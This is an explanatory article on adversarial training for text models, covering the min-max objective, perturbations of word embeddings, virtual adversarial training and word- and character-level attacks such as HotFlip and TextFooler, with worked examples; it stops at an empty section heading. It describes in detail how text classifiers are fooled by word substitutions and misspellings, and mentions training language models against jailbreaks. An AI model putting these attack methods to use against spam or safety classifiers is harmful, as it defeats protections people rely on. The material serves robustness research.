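# Adversarial training for text models on discrete inputs

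## What adversarial training is and what changes when the input is text

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an algorithm alters each example so that the current model does as badly on it as possible, and the model then learns from the altered version with the correct label. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples. They appeared in text before they appeared in images. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) traces the first ones to 2004 and to emails written to slip past spam filters. The training method, however, was developed in image classification. It relies on changing the input by a tiny amount in a direction calculated from the model, which is possible with images but not with text. Researchers have since applied the method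 to text classifiers and to large language models, which they train against jailbreaks (inputs that make a model produce content it was trained to refuse).

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss, the loss being a number that grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the adversarial version as

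$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct label. The examples come from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, which in practice is an average over the training data. $L$ is the loss, $\delta$ is a change to the input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The altered inputs $x+\delta$ that these changes produce form the perturbation set.

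The inner maximization takes one example and the current model and searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most, as an attacker would. The outer minimization then adjusts $\theta$ so that the loss is low even under that change. If the loss is low at the true worst case, no allowed change can fool the model on that example. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$, and it doesn't hold if the search missed the true maximum. With text, both choosing $\mathcal{S}$ and finding the maximum are hard.

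### How gradients solve the inner problem for images

An image is a list of pixel intensities, and $\mathcal{S}$ is usually a small ball: each intensity may move up or down by at most some radius $\varepsilon$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for every pixel, the direction in which the loss rises. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows it in repeated steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

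The search starts at a random point in the ball. Each step moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign, and the projection $\Pi$ then returns any pixel outside the ball to the nearest permitted value. (The method is called "descent" because it descends on the negative loss.) On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8 and seven steps of size 2. A pixel of intensity 100 may therefore end anywhere from 92 to 108; if a step moves it to 110, the projection returns it to 108. The model then receives an ordinary training update on the resulting image.

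This search works surprisingly well. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. A single run therefore finds a maximum about as bad as any other that gradients can reach. A weak search can make the training ineffective. When they trained with a single large step instead of several small ones, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples this produced and showed no robustness against PGD. The stronger training needs an extra forward and backward pass through the network for every step of the search. It also lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered images to 87.3%, from 95.2% with ordinary training. Under a 20-step attack, the network trained this way classified 45.8% of images correctly.

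### A film review on its way through a classifier

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) uses the positive film review "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" as an example. A sentiment classifier first splits the review into tokens. The tokens are nine words for a word-level model and several dozen characters for a character-level model. BERT, the 2018 Google language model behind many of the classifiers in this literature, uses word pieces. It keeps common words whole and breaks rarer ones into fragments, so "downbeat" might become "down" and "beat". Each token has a number, which is its place in the model's vocabulary.

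The model then uses each token's number to select a row from a matrix that has one row per vocabulary entry. The row is a vector of real numbers called the token's embedding. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) used 256 numbers per word for one of its datasets. The rest of the network combines the nine vectors and outputs a probability for "positive" and one for "negative".

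The embedding lookup prevents an attacker from using the gradient to change the words directly. Backpropagation still runs from the loss to the embeddings and gives, for each word, a direction in which the loss would rise, but the attacker has to supply words. In an invented example with two-number embeddings, "beautiful" is at (0.80, 0.30) and its nearest neighbour, "lovely", is at (0.65, 0.45). A gradient step might lead from "beautiful" to (0.78, 0.22). The network can compute an output for that point, but no word has that embedding, so nobody could type it. Rounding to the nearest word gives "beautiful" again, so the attack changes nothing. A smaller step would land even closer to "beautiful".

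Each word in the vocabulary can be represented as a one-hot vector, which is all zeros except for a single 1. Miyato and colleagues point out that such vectors cannot be perturbed by infinitesimal amounts. An attacker can still use the gradient at the embeddings to help identify which words are worth changing, but must then search among whole-word replacements, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

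Four datasets recur in the experiments:

- IMDB (sentiment): 25,000 training and 25,000 test film reviews, positive or negative, with an average length of 239 words by the count of Miyato and colleagues.
- SST-2 (sentiment): the positive-or-negative version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, made of film reviews a sentence long, like the one above.
- AG News (topic): titles and descriptions of news articles on world affairs, sports, business, or science and technology. *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015) introduced the usual selection, with 30,000 training and 1,900 test items per topic.
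- SNLI (inference): 570,152 pairs of sentences, from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). The model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.

### Three perturbation sets

Most work on text classifiers lets the attacker replace words. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) defines the set of texts the attacker can produce. Each position $i$ in a text $x$ has a list $S(x,i)$ of permitted words, including the original, and the perturbation set consists of all texts $\tilde{x}$ with $\tilde{x}_i \in S(x,i)$ at every position. In a film review, the attacker might change "best" to "better" and "films" to "movies". Jia and colleagues built their lists from each word's eight nearest neighbours in a vector space designed to keep antonyms apart, and used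 a language model to remove replacements that made the text much less probable. *SAFER* (2020) also limits the attacker to changing at most $R$ words.

Lei and colleagues illustrate how such lists work with an example in which word replacements turn "I like to eat lunch in this cafe" into "I love to have brunch in this eatery". Each replacement looks harmless on its own, though a reader might object that brunch and lunch are different meals.

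Character edits misspell words that are already in the text. Pruthi and colleagues allow the attacker to swap two adjacent letters, drop one, add one, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard. The attacker may change only the letters inside a word, and must leave very common function words and words shorter than four letters as they are, because psycholinguistic studies had found that people can still read text garbled in this way. In their example, misspelling "beautiful" as "beuatiful" changes the prediction for a film review from positive to negative. A word-level model will usually replace a misspelt word with the same placeholder for unknown words, whatever the edit, while a character-level or word-piece model receives a different input for each edit.

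The remaining set contains perturbed embeddings, which need not correspond to real text. The attacker adds a vector $r$ to the embeddings, subject to $\|r\| \le \varepsilon$. This is the same kind of ball used in image classification, so the same gradient methods can search it. Miyato and colleagues used this approach in 2016, and *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) applied a multi-step version to BERT and its successors. FreeLB is still in use. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry to a shared task on formal logic, describes tests of it on a smaller model. The team dropped it for the larger model, where another method gave the same consistency without multiplying the training time.

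The ball around a word's embedding and the word's synonyms are different sets. A synonym can lie well outside the ball, and nearly all points inside it correspond to no word. Because a perturbed embedding maps to no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer, Miyato and colleagues presented their training as a way to improve ordinary accuracy and said it was not intended as a defence. Experiments are needed to determine whether it also protects a model against altered words.

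### Why "small" has no agreed meaning for text

For an image, the radius $\varepsilon$ is a workable stand-in for "too faint to notice". The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) notes that it is unclear how to measure the distance between two words or two sentences. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argue in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable, so an imperceptible change has no clear counterpart in text.

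Researchers have put various limits in its place. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) defines a model's robustness radius on a text as the number of replaced words it can withstand. Others use a proportion, such as the replacement rate that Wang and Wang (2020) use instead of a radius in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, had to set several limits by hand before they could compare defences. Attackers could change up to 30% of the words in AG News, or about 13 words in an average 44-word item, and up to 10% in IMDB, or about 21 words in an average 208-word review. Each word had up to 50 candidate replacements, which they concede might not all be synonyms. The altered text also had to score at least 0.84 on an automatic measure of sentence similarity.

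These numbers measure different things, and an edit with a low count can still change the meaning a lot. "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" differs from Shakespeare's line by one word but means something else. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning but has obviously been altered. Both examples come from Morris and colleagues, who sort the possible requirements into preserved meaning, grammatical correctness, character overlap and an unsuspicious appearance. Which requirements matter depends on the use. A plagiarist needs good grammar, whereas a spammer can tolerate odd spelling. An edit that preserves the meaning can still change the correct label. If the task is to tell modern from Early Modern English, for example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the right answer.

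*Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) explains the bound $\varepsilon$ on embedding perturbations as a precaution against moving so far that the true label would change. A reader can judge whether an altered sentence has kept its label, but a displaced vector gives them no text to read. In practice, researchers choose $\varepsilon$ by trying values and keeping what works.

### Measuring robustness on 100 reviews

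Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 film reviews correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. An attacker then tries to alter those 90 reviews and finds an allowed change that flips the prediction for 54 of them. The classifier still labels 36 of the 100 reviews correctly, so its robust accuracy under this attack is 36%. This figure also counts the ten reviews it originally got wrong as errors. The attack success rate is 54 out of 90, or 60%.

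That last figure depends on the denominator. Here, as in Wang and Wang, it is the accuracy lost divided by the clean accuracy. Dividing by all 100 reviews would give 54%. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) also counts only examples that the model had right, so that clean accuracy does not distort the result. Li and colleagues define the rate over all texts "attempted", which could mean either, but their numbers show that they divided by clean accuracy. On AG News, an undefended BERT had a clean accuracy of 94.5%, which fell to 19.1% under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with near-synonyms. The loss of 75.4 points is 79.8% of 94.5, close to the 79.6% they report.

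A success rate on its own can also mislead. Suppose a second classifier labels 80 reviews correctly before the attack, and the attack causes it to mislabel 46 of them. The attack's success rate is 57.5%, lower than the 60% for the first classifier, but the second classifier labels only 34 attacked reviews correctly, compared with 36 for the first.

Robust accuracy is measured against a particular attack, and a better search can only lower it. Pruthi and colleagues note that their two-letter attack chooses the most damaging single edit and keeps it while looking for a second, so the score they measure is an upper bound on the classifier's true robustness. Li and colleagues limit the attacker to 50 queries per word of the text, since almost no model stays accurate against an attacker with a very large number of tries. Certified robustness gives a lower bound, through a proof that no member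 of the perturbation set changes the prediction. If such a proof covers 20 of the correctly labelled reviews and the best available attack fails to flip 36, the number that no allowed alteration can flip is between 20 and 36.

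## Perturbing word vectors instead of words, 2016–2018

Miyato and colleagues applied adversarial perturbations to word embeddings instead of to the words themselves. They wrote in 2016 that nobody had yet used adversarial training to improve a text model. Because the perturbed vectors don't correspond to any word, they proposed the method "exclusively as a means of regularizing a text classifier", rather than as a defence. Regularizing means constraining a model during training so that it does better on examples it has not seen. If a tiny change to the input sharply changes a network's prediction, the network has probably fitted chance patterns in the training data. Training on perturbed embeddings reduces this sensitivity.

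### One gradient step

The method joins the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector $s$. The perturbation is

$$r_{\mathrm{adv}} = -\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_{s}\log p(y \mid s;\hat{\theta})$$

The gradient $g$ points in the direction that increases the probability of the correct label $y$ fastest, and the minus sign reverses it. Dividing by the length of $g$ and multiplying by $\epsilon$ gives every perturbation length $\epsilon$. The loss is approximately linear over short distances, and if it were exactly linear, no other perturbation of that length would increase it more. The hat on $\theta$ means that the training update treats the perturbation as a constant, even though it depends on the parameters.

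The radius $\epsilon$ limits the combined perturbation of all the word vectors in a text. The vectors with the largest gradients move furthest, but nearly all of them move a little. The model then trains on the sum of its ordinary loss and its loss on $s + r_{\mathrm{adv}}$.

A single gradient step is a weak way to search for harmful perturbations, and training with it produced no robustness in the image experiments of Mądry and colleagues. That would be a serious flaw in a defence, but it matters less if the aim is accuracy.

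### Why the embeddings need a fixed scale

A fixed perturbation radius does little to constrain the model if the embeddings can grow. Suppose training multiplies every embedding by ten and divides the weights of the next layer by ten. The predictions on real text stay the same, but a perturbation of length 5 now has a tenth of its former effect. The adversarial loss falls even though the classifier is no smoother than before.

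Miyato and colleagues closed this loophole by normalizing the embeddings. From each vector $v_k$ they subtracted the average embedding, and they divided the result by the standard deviation, coordinate by coordinate:

$$\bar{v}_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}$$

The mean and variance weight each word by its frequency in the training texts. Without adversarial training, normalization did not improve accuracy. The error rate on the IMDB film reviews was 7.33% before normalization and 7.39% after it.

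A fixed scale also shows how small the perturbations are. In *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training*, Yasunaga, Kasai and Radev (2017) pointed out that the expected squared length of a normalized input equals its number of coordinates, $D$, so they set $\epsilon = \alpha\sqrt{D}$, with $\alpha$ at 0.01 or 0.05. They warned that at $\alpha = 1$ the perturbation would be as long as the input and could change the meaning. An average IMDB review has 239 words with 256 numbers each, or 61,184 coordinates, which gives a length of about 247. Miyato and colleagues found that a radius of 5, about 2% of that length, worked very well on this dataset.

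### Virtual adversarial training: the same idea without labels

The formula for $r_{\mathrm{adv}}$ needs the correct label, and labelled text is scarce. IMDB also includes 50,000 reviews without labels. To use them, Miyato and colleagues turned to a method that Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, had developed for images. It compares the model's prediction on the perturbed input with its own prediction on the original, and penalizes the difference:

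$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\cdot \mid s;\hat{\theta})\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid s + r_{\text{v-adv}};\theta)\,\big]$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they agree. If a perturbation moves a review from 90% positive to 60% positive, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. This calculation doesn't require the review's true label. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) explain that the method has this name because, without labels, the directions are only "virtually" adversarial.

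To find the worst perturbation, the algorithm adds a small random vector $d$ to $s$, computes the gradient of the divergence at $s + d$, and rescales that gradient to length $\epsilon$. The random vector is needed because the two predictions are identical at $r = 0$, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

This works because, close to zero, the divergence is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2} r^{T} H r$, where $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. The most damaging direction is the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue. The gradient at $d$ is roughly $Hd$, and multiplying by $H$ stretches the part of $d$ that lies along this eigenvector more than any other part. Repeating the multiplication, a procedure called power iteration, brings the result closer and closer to the eigenvector. In the 2015 experiments one round was enough, and computing the gradient of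 the penalty took at most three forward and backward passes through the network.

### What it did for accuracy

The classifier was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word. Miyato and colleagues initialized it from a language model trained on both the labelled and unlabelled texts. In their conference poster, they call this step important because perturbations of embeddings already shaped by a language model can be regarded as perturbations of "semantics". The baseline had the same pretraining and also used dropout on the embeddings, which randomly sets some of their values to zero during training. For each method, they tuned only the dropout rate and, if the method had one, the perturbation radius. The table gives the one-directional LSTM's error rates on unaltered test texts, in per cent.

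| Dataset | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 7.39 | 6.21 | 5.91 | 6.09 |
| Elec (Amazon reviews of electronics) | 6.24 | 5.61 | 5.54 | 5.40 |
| RCV1 (Reuters news by topic) | 7.40 | 7.12 | 7.05 | 6.97 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (snippets of film reviews) | 17.9 | 16.8 | 19.1 | 16.6 |
| DBpedia (Wikipedia pages by category) | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.76 | – |

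On IMDB, virtual adversarial training misclassified about 370 fewer of the 25,000 test reviews than the baseline. It matched the best published error rate, 5.94%, which came from a more complicated network that read text in both directions.

Rotten Tomatoes is the exception, because virtual adversarial training alone made the classifier worse there. The dataset has fewer than 10,000 labelled snippets, about 20 words long on average, and Miyato and colleagues added almost eight million unlabelled Amazon reviews. They suspected that the penalty on unlabelled text had outweighed the ordinary loss, so that training favoured stable predictions over correct ones.

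Miyato and colleagues call it a common misconception that adversarial training is equivalent to training on noisy examples. In a space with very many dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so it hardly raises the loss. With 61,184 coordinates, a random step typically has only about 1/247 of its length along the gradient. Their control experiments support the distinction, though random noise had some benefit. Randomly perturbing the labelled IMDB reviews gave an error of 7.20%, against 6.21% for adversarial perturbations. When the noise also covered the unlabelled reviews, the error fell to 6.78%, so some of the virtual method's advantage comes from its additional data.

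The training also changed which words had similar embeddings. A language model gives similar embeddings to words that fit the same contexts, such as "good" and "bad". In the baseline, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good". It was the 19th after adversarial training and the 21st after virtual adversarial training. Miyato and colleagues explain that the training pushes such pairs apart because it requires that a small change to a word's embedding not invert the meaning of a sentence.

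Yasunaga and colleagues also found that accuracy in labelling words by part of speech rose in all 27 languages they tested, by about a quarter of a percentage point on average. The method has not helped on every task. In *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied ordinary embedding perturbations to BERT and gained 1.2 points on the sentiment dataset SST-2, but lost 3.4 points on HellaSWAG, a test of commonsense reasoning. They also tested FreeLB and SMART, two more elaborate versions of the method. They cite studies in which random perturbations helped about as much as adversarial ones, and write that there is still no agreement on where the gains come from.

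### A ball with one word in it

In the previous section's invented example, which uses two numbers per word, "beautiful" is at (0.80, 0.30) and "lovely" is at (0.65, 0.45), a distance of 0.21. A third word, "dull", is at (0.60, 0.10), a distance of 0.28 from "beautiful". With a radius of 0.10, the ball around "beautiful" contains no other word, so the perturbed vectors the network receives during this training don't correspond to any other word.

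Suppose the gradient of the log-probability at "beautiful" is (0.3, 0.4). Its length is 0.5, so the perturbation is −0.10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.06, −0.08), and the network trains on the point (0.74, 0.22), which is not the vector of any word. *$d_X$-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024), which studies noise added to word vectors for privacy, gives a condition that also applies here. A shifted vector stays nearest to its own word as long as it moves less than half the distance towards each neighbour. Half the distance to "lovely" is 0.106, more than the radius of 0.10, so every point in the ball rounds back to "beautiful".

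Real embeddings can leave just as much empty space. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives nearest-neighbour distances for all 30,522 tokens of BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, measuring distance as the largest difference in any single coordinate. The closest pair is 0.030 apart, and the median distance is 0.106. A perturbation that changes every coordinate by less than 0.030 therefore cannot turn one token into another. Rare words in BERT also lie further from their neighbours than common words do, according to *Learning to Perturb Word Embeddings for Out-of-distribution QA* (2021), so the same radius can cover much of the distance from a common word to its neighbour but only a small part of that distance for a rare word.

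In the baseline version of the 2016 classifier, "good" and "bad" had a cosine distance of 0.361. If both vectors had length 16, which is typical for 256 normalized coordinates, they were roughly 13.6 apart. A perturbation that used its entire budget of 5 to move "good" straight toward "bad" would cover less than half that distance.

### Steering towards real words

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, wanted perturbations that a person could read. They kept the gradient step but allowed each word to move only along lines that run through other words. For a word with embedding $w$ and another word with embedding $w_k$, the direction is the unit vector

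$$d_k = \frac{w_k - w}{\|w_k - w\|_2}$$

and the perturbation is a weighted sum of such directions, $r(\alpha) = \sum_k \alpha_k d_k$. The gradient step now applies to the weights:

$$\alpha = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_{\alpha} L$$

Here $L$ is the loss, and $\alpha$ and $g$ again cover the whole text. A large positive $\alpha_k$ means that moving towards word $k$ raises the loss quickly. Computing directions to every word in the vocabulary would be too slow, so Sato and colleagues used only the ten nearest neighbours of each word and looked them up again at every training iteration.

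In the two-number example, with "lovely" and "dull" as the only neighbours, the weights are about −0.01 and 0.10, so a reader can interpret the perturbation as "replace *beautiful* with *dull*". The vector is still (0.74, 0.22) because two directions are enough to reach any point in a plane, whereas ten directions cannot reach most of a 256-dimensional space.

Sato and colleagues expected this restriction to reduce accuracy, but it mostly did not. They reran the older method in their own code for a fair comparison. On IMDB, the older method had an error of 6.12% and theirs had 6.08%, a difference of ten reviews. On Rotten Tomatoes, their method reduced the error from 15.84% to 14.24%, but on DBpedia its error was 0.99%, worse than the baseline's 0.94%. Virtual adversarial training had previously failed on Rotten Tomatoes, but in their code it lowered the error from 17.36% to 14.26%.

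Sato and colleagues made the perturbations easier to read. In a positive review, the strongest perturbation pointed from "better" to "worse". In a sentence with a grammatical error, it pointed from the wrong word, "practise", to the right one, "play". The word that best matched the older method's perturbation of "practise" was "UNFORTUNETELY". Sato and colleagues could also turn perturbations into actual texts by substituting the word with the largest weight. Changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" in a scathing review flipped the classifier's prediction from negative to positive. They gave only a few such examples and no success rate, so it is hard to judge how often the substitution works. The move from "better" to "worse" also shows that a readable perturbation may not preserve the label.

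*Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* also objects that the weights can be negative, so a perturbation can push a word away from its neighbours as well as towards them, as the −0.01 for "lovely" did above. A language model trained on the reviews assigned the perturbed sequences lower probability than those of the older method. The paper's alternative moves only about a quarter of the words, each towards a single neighbour. This brought the sequences much closer to ordinary text and left the error almost unchanged, at 6.46% compared with 6.42% for both earlier methods.

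With the best settings for all three methods, the perturbed vectors still tended to be closest to the original word. So when a perturbation is interpreted as replacing "better" with "worse", the classifier has usually been trained on a vector that is still closest to "better".

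## Searching over words and characters, 2017–2021

Training on perturbed embeddings exposes the model to few of the inputs an attacker can type. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers developed several methods that search for damaging changes to the words and characters themselves. All solve the inner maximization only approximately, and they differ in how often they run the classifier and how many successful attacks they miss.

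### Why the search is hard

If a sentence has 20 words and each has eight permitted synonyms, there are nine options at every position, counting the original word, so an attacker can produce $9^{20}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$, different texts. A computer running the classifier a million times a second would need about 385,000 years to try them all, whereas Mądry and colleagues used seven gradient steps to attack a CIFAR-10 image. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) give the general count as $(k+1)^W - 1$ for $W$ words with $k$ replacements each, excluding the original text.

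Limiting the number of changes shrinks the set of possible texts, but it is still too large to search exhaustively during training. If the attacker may replace at most four of the 20 words, about 20 million texts remain, and training would have to repeat the search for every example.

The search is hard because the effect of one replacement can depend on all the others. If every word contributed a fixed amount to the loss, regardless of the other words, the attacker could test the 160 replacements one at a time and combine the best ones, however many combinations there were.

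Lei and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case of it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Their proof uses one of these, the subset-sum problem, in which the task is to find numbers in a list that add up to a target. Suppose the numbers are 4, 7, 9 and 15 and the target is 20. Each number becomes the embedding of a word, and each word has one permitted replacement, whose embedding is zero. The classifier adds up the embeddings, and its score is highest when the total is closest to 20. The best attack replaces only the fourth word, because 4 + 7 + 9 = 20. (The formula printed in the proof maximizes the distance to the target, but the argument needs the closest total.) Any method that always found the best attack would therefore also solve subset-sum. This result concerns the worst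 case, and an ordinary film review may be much easier.

### What greedy search guarantees

Greedy search tries each possible replacement on its own, keeps the one that helps the attack most, and repeats. In the 20-word example, four rounds take at most 640 runs of the classifier.

Lei and colleagues asked when this shortcut is safe. Let $f(S)$ be the highest score for the attacker's target label that is reachable by changing only the words at the positions in $S$. The function is submodular if, for any set of positions $A$ contained in a larger set $B$, and any further position $i$,

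$$f(A \cup \{i\}) - f(A) \ \ge\ f(B \cup \{i\}) - f(B)$$

In words, changing one more position never raises the score more after other changes than it would have before them. By a classical theorem, greedy search on such functions achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase in score. That may still be too little to change the prediction.

They proved submodularity for two simplified families of text classifiers:

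- **Convolutional networks.** Filters slide over the text and respond to short groups of words, and the network keeps only each filter's largest response. The proof requires that the groups don't overlap, that the output layer has no negative weights, and that every permitted replacement raises the response of every filter or leaves it unchanged. Once one word has produced a large response, a second word can add only the amount by which it exceeds the first.
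- **Recurrent networks whose memory is a single number.** The weights on the memory and the output must be positive, and the activation function must rise ever more slowly. Each successful change then moves the network to a flatter part of the curve, where the next change has less effect.

The networks that Lei and colleagues attacked in their experiments don't meet these conditions. Their recurrent classifier, for instance, had 512 hidden units.

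Here is an invented example of what can happen when the conditions don't hold. A convolutional network with one filter, which responds to praise, classifies a two-word review. It labels the review positive if the filter's largest response is above 2.

| Text | Responses | Largest response | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb, delightful | 3, 3 | 3 | positive |
| fine, delightful | 1, 3 | 3 | positive |
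| superb, pleasant | 3, 1 | 3 | positive |
| fine, pleasant | 1, 1 | 1 | negative |

Neither replacement changes anything alone, but together they flip the label. A greedy search that accepts only improvements stops at the first step. One that also accepts neutral changes will succeed on these two words, but in a longer review it may first use up its allowance on other words that help slightly. The theorem doesn't apply because these replacements lower the filter's response.

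### HotFlip: scoring every replacement with one gradient

Greedy search runs the classifier once for every candidate. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimated all the candidates' effects from a single gradient instead. Replacing symbol $a$ with symbol $b$ at position $i$ moves the input from the embedding $e_a$ to the embedding $e_b$. If the loss $L$ were linear in between, it would change by

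$$(e_b - e_a)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e_i} L$$

which is the difference between the two embeddings multiplied by the gradient at that position. (The paper writes the same quantity with one-hot vectors, as the gradient's entry for $b$ minus its entry for $a$.)

In the two-number example from the previous sections, "beautiful" is at (0.80, 0.30), and the gradient of the loss there is (−0.3, −0.4). Moving to "dull", at (0.60, 0.10), gives a score of (−0.20)(−0.3) + (−0.20)(−0.4) = 0.14. Moving to "lovely", at (0.65, 0.45), gives −0.015. HotFlip would choose "dull" because it has the higher score, even though it changes the meaning, so an attack on words also needs a rule that preserves meaning.

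HotFlip scores every possible single-character replacement with one forward and one backward pass through the network. A 250-character news item with a 69-symbol alphabet has 17,000 such replacements. To make several changes, HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps the $b$ best partly altered texts after each step and computes a new gradient for each. Making $r$ changes takes on the order of $br$ forward and $br$ backward passes.

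The estimate is reliable only for short moves, and a replacement can be a long move. Suppose the loss curves downwards on the way to "dull", with a second derivative of −4 in that direction. The squared distance is 0.08, so the curvature subtracts ½ × 4 × 0.08 = 0.16, and the loss falls by 0.02 instead of rising by 0.14. Lei and colleagues add that common activation functions have kinks. The linear estimate also ignores interactions between words. It makes the NP-hard problem easy, since the attacker only has to pick the positions with the highest scores, but the answer may be wrong for the real network.

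Lei and colleagues compared search methods by attacking a convolutional classifier of Yelp reviews, allowing each method the same replacements for up to 20% of the words. Choosing replacements by the gradient alone fooled the classifier on 9.1% of the reviews, while greedy search using the classifier's scores fooled it on 45.0%. Their own method reached 55.9% in about a quarter of the greedy search's time. It uses the gradient only to pick five promising words, then runs the classifier on the combinations of their replacements, so it can find pairs such as "fine" and "pleasant" if both positions are among the five. Part of its advantage may come from the classifier keeping some dropout switched on during the attack. Lei and colleagues suspect that this noise hid the small gains from single replacements.

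HotFlip was very effective on characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues used it to attack a character-level classifier of AG News, with a beam search that kept ten candidate texts and could change up to 10% of the characters. On more than 90% of the items, the classifier gave a wrong topic a probability of at least 0.9. For example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in an article about Soweto moved it from world news to science and technology.

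Word replacements worked far less often. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the old and new words to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and excluded very common function words and other forms of the same word. With one or two replacements, they found adversarial versions of only 41 sentences, or 2% of those the sentiment classifier had labeled correctly. They concluded that such attacks were less of a threat to word-level models. Later attacks, which changed more words under looser rules, succeeded much more often.

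HotFlip was also fast enough to use in training, at least in a reduced form that makes all the changes at once after a single backward pass. Training with this form lowered the success rate of the beam-search attack from 98.2% to 69.3%. Perturbing the character embeddings instead, following Miyato and colleagues, lowered it only to 87.4%.

### Ranking the words first

HotFlip needs the model's gradients. An attacker who can only submit texts and read off the output probabilities has to learn in some other way which words matter. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which became a standard attack of this kind. It works as follows:

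1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct label falls. (If the deletion changes the prediction, add the rise in the new label's probability.) Rank the words by this score and drop function words such as "the".
2. For the highest-ranked word, look up as many as 50 close neighbours among word vectors adjusted to keep antonyms apart. Discard those with a different part of speech and those that change an automatic measure of sentence meaning too much.
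3. Run the classifier on each remaining candidate. If any of them flips the prediction, choose the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stop.
4. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability most, if any does, and move on to the next word.

Suppose a classifier gives "a beautiful and moving film" a 0.95 probability of being positive. Removing "beautiful" lowers the probability to 0.60, and removing "moving" lowers it to 0.80, so the attack replaces "beautiful" first. Changing it to "gorgeous" gives 0.55, which is still positive, so the attack keeps "gorgeous" and replaces "moving" with "touching". This lowers the probability to 0.45 and flips the label.

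On IMDB reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words, using 1,134 queries (runs of the classifier under attack) per review. On AG News, it reduced accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5% but changed 22% of the words.

Ranking the words saves many queries because the search visits each word only once, in a fixed order. It also has the same weakness as single replacements. In "superb, delightful", deleting either word leaves the filter's largest response at 3, so both words get an importance of zero.

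Other attacks vary one of the two stages. PWWS (probability-weighted word saliency, 2019) scores each word by multiplying the change from masking it by the largest gain from any of its synonyms. This favours words that have a damaging replacement, but it requires trying every synonym of every word before the attack begins. The Greedy Attack of Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, masks each word, selects the $k$ most important, and tries the same 500 frequent words at each. Changing five words in a 240-word review therefore takes 240 + 5 × 500 = 2,740 queries. The replacements need not be synonyms, so the results can be absurd. In a question about pranks, the attack replaced "yogurt" with "sex".

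BERT-Attack (2020) uses BERT to predict candidate words that fit a given position. These suit the sentence better than entries from a fixed synonym list, although a word can fit the context and still change the meaning. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, report that BERT-Attack reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News to 10.6% with 213 queries per text. They also point out that when a rare word consists of several word pieces, BERT-Attack has to score combinations of pieces, and the number of combinations grows exponentially.

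### Breeding altered texts

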